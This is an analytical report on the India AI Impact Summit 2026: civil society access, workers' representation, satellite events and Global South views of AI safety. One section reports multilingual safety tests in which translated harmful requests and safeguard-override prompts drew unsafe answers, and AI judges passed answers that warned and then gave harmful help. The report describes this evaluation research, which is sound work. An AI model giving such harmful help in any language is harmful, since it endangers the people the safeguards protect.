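Gupta's most persuasive point, which does not depend on keywords, is that business leaders had a CEO Roundtable with the prime minister but there was no "Civil Society Plenary" of similar standing. The speaker lists from 19 February, when both the Leaders' Plenary and the roundtable took place, support this.

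Before the summit, PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026), a notice on the prime minister's website, announced more than 500 "Global AI Leaders". It listed around 100 chief executives and founders, 150 academics and researchers, and 400 technology chiefs, vice-presidents and philanthropists. These groups total 650, so some people may be counted twice. The notice has no category for unions, rights groups or community organisations.

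| Session on 19 February | Speakers | Civil society speakers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' Plenary, first part | India, 18 other countries and the International Monetary Fund | None |
| Leaders' Plenary, second part | Ministers and officials from about 30 countries, the EU and three UN bodies | None |
| CEO Roundtable | 29 business leaders and investors, Narendra Modi, Ashwini Vaishnaw and former UK prime minister Rishi Sunak | None |

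Ten of the 19 countries in the first part of the plenary were European, according to Digital Watch. The others were India, Brazil, Bolivia, Guyana, Bhutan, Sri Lanka, Kazakhstan, Mauritius and Seychelles. The second part included seven African countries. Hicks and Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the International Labour Organization, were the nearest the plenary came to speakers for rights groups and workers, but both spoke as UN officials.

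Speaking in the plenary did not necessarily give a country a say in the decisions. Guyana's president asked for practical help for countries with little capacity to adopt AI. By then the wording of the declaration had been essentially settled for at least nine days, and it commits no country to provide such help. The governments that shaped the text must have done so earlier and in private, so speaker lists cannot show who decided what.

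The roundtable was narrower still. Four of the 29 business speakers represented Indian companies (Reliance, Tata, Airtel and Infosys), and a fifth represented G42 of the UAE, a country included in broader definitions of the Global South. None represented a company from Africa or Latin America, and more than half represented American businesses. Julie Sweet of Accenture was the only woman among the session's 32 listed speakers. Modi later said the event had brought together "various stakeholders from the world of AI, technology and innovation", according to PMIndia's *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable* (2026).

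Gupta had warned that the summit's structure would let AI companies negotiate rules directly with governments. The Digital Watch transcript supports a milder version of this. Most executives used their few minutes to praise India and describe their investments, and none drafted rules, but some raised policy. Roy Jakobs of Philips discussed how companies could regulate themselves and "regulate together" with the government, and he wanted to make Indian data easier to use for research. Brad Smith of Microsoft asked for Modi's help in keeping technology services moving across borders.

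This kind of access can produce quick results. Nandan Nilekani of Infosys told the roundtable that Modi had made a suggestion on 8 January, and that by 11 February an AI service on cattle health was running for the 3.6 million farmers of the dairy cooperative Amul. That may be very good for the farmers. A union leader given the same few minutes could have raised job losses, which the declaration does not mention.

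Alanoca and Okolo report that civil society organisations were shut out of the main discussions that day, when the major technology executives attended. Security was part of the reason, because organisers closed the venue to the public for the prime minister's visit, but it does not explain why they included 29 business leaders and no union or rights group. Hosts have a reason to court executives, because the same industry leaders ignore other international forums on AI governance, as the AI Now Institute (2026) points out. The executives' attendance is therefore one of the few things this series can offer that other forums cannot, but securing it does not require excluding everyone else.

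Civil society organisations could advise and meet each other through consultations, expert groups and some officially recognised satellite events, but they did not get comparable access to heads of government.

### The countries that were missing before

New Delhi looks better against the earlier record of AI governance. The figures that Chesterman cites on membership of the main AI initiatives come from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the Secretary-General. It looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The UN has 193 members, so only 75 had joined even one. (That 118 is also the approximate number of countries at New Delhi is a coincidence.)

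The summit series was part of this problem. Two of the seven initiatives were the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, both from meetings to which few countries were invited. A third was a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have joined all seven initiatives. The number of countries that joined none is therefore more informative than the number that joined all of them.

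The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Including these would have removed most of the absences, because almost every country belongs to the bodies that adopted them. The UN measured exclusion from smaller groups, where the richer countries did much of their early work on AI.

New Delhi brought in at least 43 or so countries that had belonged to none of the seven initiatives, if about 118 UN members took part and only 75 had belonged to any. By the same reasoning, at least 15 of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration had belonged to none. The real numbers are probably higher, since some of the 75 stayed away or did not sign.

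Attendance rose, and many governments had more chance to speak, but it is much less certain that they gained influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active part in shaping the Paris summit's results, but still finds that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. A "meaningful voice" is harder to measure than a signature, and the agency's figure may be partly based on the earlier UN count. The UN General Assembly has since set up a Global Dialogue on AI governance, open to governments and other stakeholders, so countries can now join at least one international discussion of the subject without an invitation from a summit host.

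## What civil society and grassroots groups reported

Most people with a pass to the New Delhi summit could not use it on 19 February, when Narendra Modi, other heads of government and the chief executives of the big AI companies spoke. Accounts of that day by several people from civil society differ on whom the organisers kept out.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) says that civil society "was not permitted to attend". Its four writers work for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, which together ran two days of events that week. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson made a similar complaint from a summit panel. Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI. In *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing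 the public*, published in Deccan Herald, she describes a wider exclusion, in which most attendees missed the day's entire programme.

Tennison's account fits better with that day's security closure and suggests that nobody singled out the critics. But the exception for business leaders did not cover civil society, so a human rights organisation that had flown in for the week would have had the same access as a visiting student.

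These witnesses all want civil society or the public to have more influence, so they had reason to notice a slight. Their account of the closure is credible and supported by the official speaker lists, but their claims about the motive behind it are less credible.

### Late panels, blocked roads and evictions

Nelson's own panel had the last slot of the week, in a distant room. The digital rights group Access Now also had its session on AI and cybersecurity on the last afternoon, but it was in an official venue and Denmark's technology ambassador was on the panel.

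Two late sessions are weak evidence that organisers gave critics the worst slots, because any programme has late sessions. There are also counterexamples. The World Bank's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists a morning session at the main venue where Chenai Chair was due to speak alongside OpenAI's chief economist. Chair directs Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports on a panel that warned that AI could deepen inequality if communities had no part in designing it. Critics could clearly get onto the programme, but only a count of the whole timetable would show whether they got worse slots.

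Attendees also had trouble getting to sessions. Delhi's police close roads completely when important visitors travel, and with dozens of heads of state and executives in the city, the closures caused hours-long traffic jams, according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026). *THE TALK* (2026), the daily bulletin of the Indian consumer group CUTS, reports that crowds overwhelmed the entry system on the second day and describes the crush as a sign of enthusiasm.

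The most serious allegation is that homeless people living along Mathura Road were forcibly evicted because it was the main route to the venue. Gupta wrote the day before the opening that this had happened over the previous week. He also described boys painting the railings with their bare hands in the morning traffic. Gupta is a lawyer who uses the road every other day to reach the courts, so he was well placed to see the change. But he is a single witness and a critic of the government. He does not say how many people had to leave, who removed them or where they went, and he does not quote any of them.

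### The Youth Congress protest

On 20 February, at least 11 people protested inside the main venue, according to Scroll's *Protest at AI summit*. They belonged to the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. In India TV's *AI Summit protest* (2026), witnesses said the protesters stood up in one of the halls, took off their shirts and shouted slogans.

The protesters' T-shirts showed Modi and Donald Trump, with slogans against the government and the trade deal between India and the United States, according to Deccan Herald's *Shirtless protest*. They were not protesting about AI, so the protest is evidence of how India's authorities treated dissent at the summit but offers very little evidence of demands for AI rules.

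Delhi Police accused the protesters of rioting and promoting enmity between groups, and alleged that they had scuffled with security staff. According to News Arena India, officers had arrested 11 people by late February, including the Youth Congress president, Uday Bhanu Chib. Modi said the protest "broke all norms". Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, responded to the arrests by saying that peaceful protest is not a crime.

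The courts were more lenient than the police. A magistrate released Chib on bail on 28 February. Another soon granted bail to nine members, observing that the protest looked like symbolic political expression and that holding them before trial could amount to premature punishment. The case continues. Police have since filed a charge sheet, and on 24 October a judge refused to return Chib's passport, according to Webindia123's *AI Summit Protest case* (2026).

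Most host governments would remove people who interrupted a session at an international summit. Charges of rioting and a case still running eight months later are a much heavier response, and an Indian group considering a protest over AI would probably have noticed. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes civic space in India as shrinking at unprecedented speed, and Gupta links this trend to what he considers sparse participation by Indian civil society. This link is difficult to test because the surviving accounts come from people who had the money and confidence to attend. Organisations that stay away rarely announce that they did so out of caution, or because they could not get a visa or afford a hotel. Gupta reports that some Delhi rooms cost $6,000 a night that week.

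### What the organisers can point to

India has a reasonable defence. This was the first summit in the series open to the public, and Hickok and colleagues, who are among its critics, also credit the government with setting up working groups and expert groups, accrediting events that outside organisations ran beforehand, putting civil society sessions on the main agenda and recognising satellite events. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth*, a page on the official website, lists some of the pre-summit events, such as a session on women in the AI economy by the Indian non-profit The/Nudge Institute. By comparison, few civil society groups got into Bletchley, and the Paris organisers restricted access to the main summit.

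Hickok and colleagues object that the government granted this space rather than negotiating it. A host that grants access can also withdraw it, as happened for a day on 19 February, and civil society groups had no agreed rules to appeal to.

Officials also said before the opening that participants included farmers and "grassroots stakeholders", according to Bizz Buzz's *India positions Global South at the heart of AI policy*. They gave no numbers and named no organisations. Farmers may well have come, but visiting an exhibition is not the same as helping to write a charter through a farmers' union.

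### Who spoke for workers

Several events in and around the summit were about work, but the speakers were mostly executives, officials, researchers and charity staff. In Scroll's *Beyond the glitter of the AI summit*, Nandita Haksar, who has written a book about automation and Suzuki's workers in India, counted a single session on employability, which is too low.

| Event | Subject | Speakers or organisers |
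|---|---|---|
| Building Inclusive Societies with AI | India's informal workers | Heads of Salesforce India, Deloitte South Asia and a development foundation, and a Maharashtra state official |
| Women, Work, and the Future of AI | Women in data annotation and gig work | Speakers from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft Research, the data-work organisation Karya, a think tank and film |
| Session on AI and labour markets | Jobs and social protection | Kenya's technology envoy and a Microsoft policy director, among others |
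| Policy roundtable on the future of work | AI, work and digital public infrastructure | Organised by Aapti Institute, Jan Sahas and a Bosch foundation |
| Conclave on inclusion and the future of work (planned) | A declaration covering gig workers and farmers, among others | Organised by a chamber of commerce for Dalit entrepreneurs |

The details come from Digital Watch's *Building Inclusive Societies with AI* (2026), the CUTS bulletin for the opening day, Udaya News, the Aapti Institute's event page and DICCI's *Concept Note AI for Inclusion and the Future of Work 2026* (2026). None names a trade union, a gig workers' association or a farmers' organisation among the speakers or organisers, which suggests that professional organisations spoke in workers' place. The closest to a workers' group is Jan Sahas, a non-profit that works with migrant labourers.

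Arundhati Bhattacharya of Salesforce India said that large companies and the government were among the worst at paying people on time, and asked who would be responsible for carrying out the recommendations in all the reports India produces. Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, argued that workers need strong social protection as well as retraining.

But an outsider is likely to miss some things. Aditya Natraj, who runs the development foundation, mentioned the rating platform UrbanClap, now called Urban Company, as one model for bringing manual workers together and assuring customers of quality. In January, scores of women who work through the company had protested outside its Jaipur office against exploitative conditions and control by algorithm, according to Counterview's *'Slavery-like situations'* (2026). Their women-led union could have told the panel what it is like to work under a rating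 system.

India had organised workers with something to say about AI. Progressive International's *India's gig workers strike for dignity and protection* (2025) reports that nearly 40,000 delivery workers went on strike on 25 December over falling incomes, ten-minute delivery targets and arbitrary decisions by algorithms. Trade unions also held a nationwide strike four days before the summit, though over new labour laws. These unions may never have asked for a place at the summit, but a government looking for workers' representatives would have found them easily.

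Workers had an indirect route into the summit through the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions sit alongside governments and employers. India developed one of the summit's playbooks with the ILO and presents it as a guide to protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI, according to the Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026). It is unclear how much unions contributed to the playbook. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *India AI Summit* (2026) found that informal, migrant and data workers got less attention during the week than white-collar jobs.

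### Why data workers are hard to find at a summit

Data workers label the images and text that AI systems learn from, and screen out disturbing material. *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (Kalia, 2026) is an interview with Joan Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia, two founders of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The interview is not about the summit, but in it they explain why data workers seldom appear in public. Kinyua says workers sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to join unions, so the association keeps its membership secret and avoids organising online. All members except the three founders still do data work and could lose their jobs if they spoke on a public panel. Many also fear that the companies will move the work to another country if Kenyans complain.

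The association also cannot afford counsellors for members who have spent months watching violent or pornographic material, let alone many flights. Kinyua says its founders took it upon themselves to join conversations "where we were not invited".

Kinyua did contribute to the debate around New Delhi, but through critics of the summit. The AI Now Institute interviewed her for *Human Capital*, part of a series it published with Aapti Institute and The Maybe. *Introducing the Series* also lists Nikhil Dey, a founder of a workers' and farmers' organisation in Rajasthan, as the contributor on accountability. In July, two Aapti researchers proposed in The Wire's *India Wants to Lead the AI Race* that expert bodies on AI policy should include data workers. The proposal is sensible, although here too researchers were making the case on workers' behalf.

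### MAP-AI and the other satellite events

The largest civil society gathering of the week was a satellite event. Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) is a joint project of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, MAP-AI held seven preparatory meetings, including ones in Oslo, Cape Town and Buenos Aires, and helped 52 experts, mostly from the Global Majority, attend the summit.

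On 16 February it brought together close to 300 people from universities, civil society, think tanks and funders, without governments or companies, to share research and prepare for the week. The next day's meeting, which had official recognition and was also open to governments and companies, drew over 400 participants from more than 55 countries.

Civil society made up 40% of the people whose sector the organisers recorded (144 of 360). Foundations accounted for 15%, government for 13%, and industry and academia for 10% each. The rest came from international bodies, think tanks, industry associations, the press and elsewhere. The organisers had no separate category for unions or community groups.

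| Region | Participants on 17 February | Share |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | About 98 | 31% |
| North America | About 71 | 22% |
| Africa | About 56 | 18% |
| Europe | About 40 | 13% |
| Latin America | About 21 | 7% |
| Southeast and East Asia | About 15 | 5% |
| International or global | About 14 | 4% |
| Australia and the Pacific | About 4 | 1% |

These regional figures total only about 319 people, so they omit at least a fifth of the participants. Still, they show how hard it is to offset the effects of money and distance on attendance. MAP-AI was meant to bring in the Global Majority and paid for dozens of people to travel, yet North America had a larger share of participants than Africa. Without that support, the gap would almost certainly have been wider. The low figure for Southeast and East Asia also fits Nelson's complaint about the summit's dates, since 17 February was Lunar New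 Year's Day, though travel costs could explain it too.

This gathering was much more representative than the main stage. Over half of the participants in the regional count came from South Asia, Africa and Latin America. But its participants worked on AI policy for a living, and its sponsors included Google, Amazon and Airbnb alongside foundations such as MacArthur. Even the main alternative to the official programme therefore relied partly on the industry's money, though the sponsorship does not show that the companies influenced the discussion.

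Other groups met separately. IT for Change gathered more than 40 organisations and researchers, mainly from the Global South, to discuss what economic and ecological conditions AI should have to meet before deployment. It also ran a closed 90-minute discussion with the Australian government about public control of data. The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, which had begun alongside the Paris summit, brought together campaigners and researchers who study how the public can take part in decisions about AI. On the evening of 19 February, after the closed day at the main venue, Access Now, Aapti and AI Now hosted a public conversation about what was "being left unsaid in official rooms".

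Alanoca and Okolo observe that such events have become more formal as the official programme has narrowed. This gives critics a regular place to meet, but it may also help hosts justify their absence from the main sessions.

### One path to an official result

MAP-AI's input to the companies' language commitment is the only reported case of civil society influencing an official result in New Delhi.

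The project's staff began talking to the Indian government in March 2025, almost a year before the summit, and joined two of its expert groups. The minister announced the commitment on 19 February, only two days after MAP-AI's 400-person meeting. Any influence must therefore have come mostly from the months of work in the expert groups, and the meeting probably contributed little.

The project's summary does not include an earlier draft or identify any wording that changed. An obvious alternative explanation is that the host and the companies already had reasons to want what campaigners were asking for. India wanted AI that works in its languages, Indian signatories such as Sarvam build models for those languages, and Google and OpenAI want customers who speak them.

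Influence is better judged on the issues where interests diverged. Hickok and colleagues fault the declaration for not addressing human rights and for having no way to track commitments, and civil society got nothing on either point. They conclude that the summit's wider participation "did little to connect" civil society discussions to decisions. This is probably the most reliable judgement available, because they helped to run MAP-AI and had reason to advertise its success. The input on languages may have been real, but it was a small exception.

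### Whether to attend at all

The AI Now Institute and its partners asked civil society groups, "Should we even engage?" The groups were hesitant partly because they preferred national and local campaigns. They also doubted the summit process, because organisers shared little information and some consultations looked like a formality.

Indian labour law offers some support for putting national campaigns first. The state of Karnataka has passed an act that requires platform companies to handle workers' grievances, help pay for their social security and share information about automated systems, according to The Wire. The ILO, where unions have votes, adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 that will bind the countries that ratify it. A gig workers' union with a small budget could reasonably conclude that a week in Karnataka or at the ILO would be more useful than a week at an AI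 summit, where it would have no vote and could win only a voluntary promise.

Bletchley is a more complicated precedent. Over 100 signatories, including unions that represent millions of workers, wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about existing harms such as management by algorithm and biometric surveillance. The AI Fringe, a series of events, gave critics another platform, and a People's Panel on AI, made up of 11 members of the public, observed and discussed events and made recommendations. A few civil society organisations joined the official discussions with ministers and company heads, but complained afterwards that the summit treated a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI. Tennison, who gives this history, still sees these organisations' influence in the chair's summary, and thinks Bletchley came closer than any later summit to bringing AI's advocates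 face to face with their critics.

If Tennison is right, a handful of people in a small meeting had more effect than thousands at an open one. This suggests that invitations to meetings where officials and companies talk are worth accepting, and that a general pass is much less valuable. However, her organisation works on public participation, so she may be inclined to see signs of it in an official summary.

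At the Paris summit, civil society had seats on a steering committee and in working groups. Hickok and colleagues call the results variable. Many groups used France's theme of public-interest AI to argue for action against the market power of the largest companies. AI Now recalls that news coverage was mostly about President Macron's promotion of French AI firms.

The best argument for going to New Delhi was the chance to meet other civil society groups, largely outside the official programme. *Nothing new on the horizon?* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, found "little space and scarce visibility" for civil society at the summit. But the group's staff had gone mainly to build coalitions, and they met dozens of other organisations from the Global South. Groups in Santiago, Nairobi and Delhi seldom have the money to meet one another, and a summit gives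 funders a reason to pay for the flights. Those contacts could help in national campaigns as well as at the next summit, so the choice is less stark than AI Now's question implies.

AI Now took a middle course, publishing its own series, co-hosting the evening event and criticising the declaration in the press without relying on the official programme. After the summit, in *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026), it urged people to keep demanding evidence for promises about AI's benefits.

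A group can follow that course only if it can afford to be in the host city. Alanoca and Okolo warn that Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world and that visas will be a barrier. They want meaningful support for the participants who need it most. The Global Network Initiative planned to raise lessons from the New Delhi summit with the Swiss government at RightsCon, an international conference on digital rights.

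## What Global South governments, researchers and groups mean by AI safety

People in the Global South use "AI safety" to mean at least five things. For some, it means stopping harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful loss of welfare. Others worry that developers test their models in too few languages and settings, that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe in countries that build none of it, or that relying on foreign systems is dangerous. Many governments think the greatest risk is missing AI's benefits. One person can hold several of these views, but they lead to different priorities for a regulator with a small staff.

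### Harms that already happen

Research ICT Africa, a South African policy research organisation, argues that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks while ignoring immediate harms in its region. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, it cites AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It wants somebody to be accountable for an AI system at every stage, from design to monitoring after release.

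India's welfare system shows why testing an AI model can miss such harms. The AI Now Institute reports that automated decisions have locked people out of benefits with little accountability. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) notes that people without Aadhaar, India's digital identity, have also had trouble getting food subsidies. The software in such cases can be very simple. A family that loses its rations needs a quick appeal and an official who can restore them, which a better model does not provide.

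Surveillance can be dangerous because the technology works. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists there had little confidence that the government would respect people's rights. More accurate cameras would misidentify fewer innocent people, but they would also make protesters easier to find.

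Model tests don't measure working conditions at all. A chatbot could pass every safety test even if the people who labelled its training data worked under the conditions that Kenya's Data Labelers Association complains about.

### Tests in the wrong language or setting

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may not refuse it in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that anyone can download. The researchers machine-translated harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second AI model judged whether each answer was safe. On the 75 requests the researchers counted, Llama gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each other language. In total, 35 of the 375 answers in those five languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

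The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A model that gave unsafe answers 2% of the time would still give none in 75 requests about a fifth of the time. The 375 answers came from the same 75 requests, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 375 different requests would be. The AI judge may also have made more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

In a larger joint test, government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK compared the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers each decided whether an answer was both safe and relevant.

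On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Answers in English were usually slightly better than those in other languages, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of English. Weak results also occurred in languages with a lot of text online. When prompts tried to override safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese and Korean, as well as in Kiswahili (Swahili). On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm, so a Kenyan hospital's choice of model could matter more than the average gap between Kiswahili and English.

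Both models are now old, so the findings about the AI judge are probably more useful than the scores. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Developers use AI judges because people cannot read every answer, so a poor judge could lead them to believe that a model is safe in a language where it is not.

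The test was also limited because most languages had few reviewers and each language had only one run. The Canadian team also found that translating a prompt does not always make it fit the local setting. It translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts meant to test malicious use did not make sense.

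### Who runs the tests

Kenya's role in these exercises shows that a country can contribute to testing without being able to do it alone. In the language test, Kenyan staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), they built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models in either exercise. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. Automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

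Poverty does not fully explain this division of work, since there is no record of Canada running the models either. The published reports cannot show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Still, Kenya might not be able to repeat the test when a company releases a new model.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects about Africa from 2022 to 2025. They judged African researchers highly independent in only two: Sunbird AI's speech recognition work in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African language project. In both, the researchers controlled the design and resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test.

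More computing power would not always have helped. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours of GPU time. Researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade GPU to study fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. Adan and colleagues therefore want participants in joint tests to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the testing and be free to publish.

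### Catastrophes in countries that build no frontier AI

Some African researchers work on the same dangers that dominated the Bletchley summit. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect advanced AI's risks to have disproportionately severe effects in Africa. They want the region to build its own expertise, starting with a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council.

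In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) describe how such a disaster might happen and how to test for it. Most of them work at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, or the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. They define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP.

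A threshold based on GDP is much lower for small economies than OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework counts economic damage as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most African countries produce in a year. Ireri and colleagues' threshold would be $5 billion in a $100 billion economy. A company using only OpenAI's dollar figure could overlook the economic ruin of a whole country, although OpenAI also counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe.

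In their framework, a severe risk needs a hazard, people or systems exposed to it, and a weakness that makes the damage worse. AI must also magnify the danger, and the harm must come too quickly for people and governments to cope. For example, a fault in an AI system that manages electricity might be a nuisance where hospitals have backup power but deadly where they do not. Testing only the system's answers would give the same result in both places.

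Ireri and colleagues are more cautious about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They doubt that Africa would produce its own kinds of misalignment, but think unfamiliar conditions there could expose failures that exist everywhere. Developers outside Africa therefore have a self-interested reason to fund tests there. The paper offers a method but no measurements, so it cannot show how likely any of these disasters are.

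The field is small. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the people doing AI safety work in Africa can be "counted on two hands". That is too low under a broad definition, since *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* alone has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. It may be closer to the number who work full-time on frontier risks. Some of the money comes from abroad. For example, the British and Canadian governments supported one author's work on Ireri and colleagues' paper.

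Outside Africa, Concordia AI in Beijing helped write the International AI Safety Report. But China, unlike Kenya, builds frontier models and can regulate their developers directly. Kenya can restrict how people use a model within its borders, but it cannot stop a foreign company from training one that helps somebody start a pandemic. This is the best argument for giving countries like Kenya a say in international rules, even if they never build a frontier model.

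### Dependence on foreign systems

Segun and colleagues treat outside influence as a safety risk in its own right. They describe American and Chinese companies' expansion in Africa as something like "a digital land grab", and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres there. Part of the worry is who can turn a system off, a concern Mistral's chief executive also raised in New Delhi.

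Dependence can also weaken safety testing, because a team that needs more free credits from a company for its next study has a reason not to embarrass that company. Masakhane, the African language research network, used free credits from OpenAI when it tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for its Uhura benchmark. Nothing suggests that the credits changed the results.

Owning part of the technology does not necessarily solve the problem. India built an open national payments system, but the AI Now Institute points out that Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it. One of the essays by Singh and colleagues argues that India should give up on complete self-sufficiency and become hard to replace in parts of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors. This is plausible for India but much less so for a country without an electronics industry.

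National control can also make present harms worse. Segun and colleagues report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. A platform under full government control would have had no reason to refuse, so depending on a foreign company may be less dangerous for a journalist in Lagos.

### The risk of missing the benefits

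Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, summed up this concern in 2026: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Iluobe and Selvan (2026) quote the remark in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union.

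All fourteen strategies and frameworks put a high emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan rated the emphasis on safety low in six of them and high only in Nigeria's and Morocco's. Governments that discussed risks mostly focused on near-term ones such as disinformation, privacy, bias and job losses. Leaders' speeches could also emphasize safety less than official documents did, as in Ethiopia, where the strategy rated medium to high on safety but the speeches rated low.

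These ratings depend on the judgement of two researchers, who left out some statements in languages they could not cover. A strategy also shows what a government wants people to hear, which may be quite different from what its ministries do.

There is still a serious case for adopting AI quickly. Mishra reports that rich countries are adopting it twice as fast as the rest of the world. If AI helps a clinic diagnose tuberculosis earlier, people also die when its adoption is delayed. Singh and colleagues cite Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courts and now being tested in Africa. They think it should transfer well because it needs few resources and the countries share a common law tradition. But they also want the summit's collection of AI success stories to include failures, since a health ministry that reads only about successes will probably expect too much.

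Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that have already developed. Disinformation and surveillance are harming people now, and governments will find it hard to change systems and contracts once they depend on them. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". That goes a little too far, because a safety review takes staff and time that a poor ministry may not have. But a welfare system that wrongly stops people's benefits also fails as a development project.

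### India, Brazil and the African Union

Governments in the Global South have turned these concerns into very different policies.

| | India | Brazil | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AI governance guidelines, November 2025 | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Continental AI strategy, July 2024 |
| Approach | Encourage innovation and avoid heavy compliance | Give people rights and large companies clearer duties | Promote development and address risks to African societies |
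| Legal force | None | Binding if it becomes law | None |
| Latest position | Guidance, open to periodic review | Vote postponed until after the October 2026 elections | Endorsed, with a binding regional agreement a possible later step |

Under India's guidelines, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, regulators should reduce "real harms" but "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". The guidelines favour "techno-legal" methods, which build rules into the technology. This could work well for things software can check, such as whether a person consented to share data, but it is a poor substitute for a hearing when a system has wrongly refused someone a benefit.

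Brazil's AI bill starts from the rights of the people AI affects. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review. The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the lead deputy was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the bill had been delayed until after the elections. There was no sign of a vote by early December.

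At a Senate event in August, experts and officials wanted the AI law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). A separate bill on AI consumer rights, which passed a committee in June, includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, as TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports.

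Brazil's main AI bill gives Brazilians no enforceable rights until Congress passes it, so the contrast between India and Brazil is weaker in practice than on paper. Brazil does have strict AI rules for the 2026 elections, but its electoral court issued them.

The African Union's strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm, unlike the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by how risky they are. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes its four categories:

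- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and poor data protection.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include misinformation, damage to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

This list includes unequal access among its structural risks, so it covers missing out on AI's benefits as well as being harmed by AI. It has no category for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Regulators can use it to see what to look for, but not to decide how strict to be, which the EU's risk levels are meant to determine.

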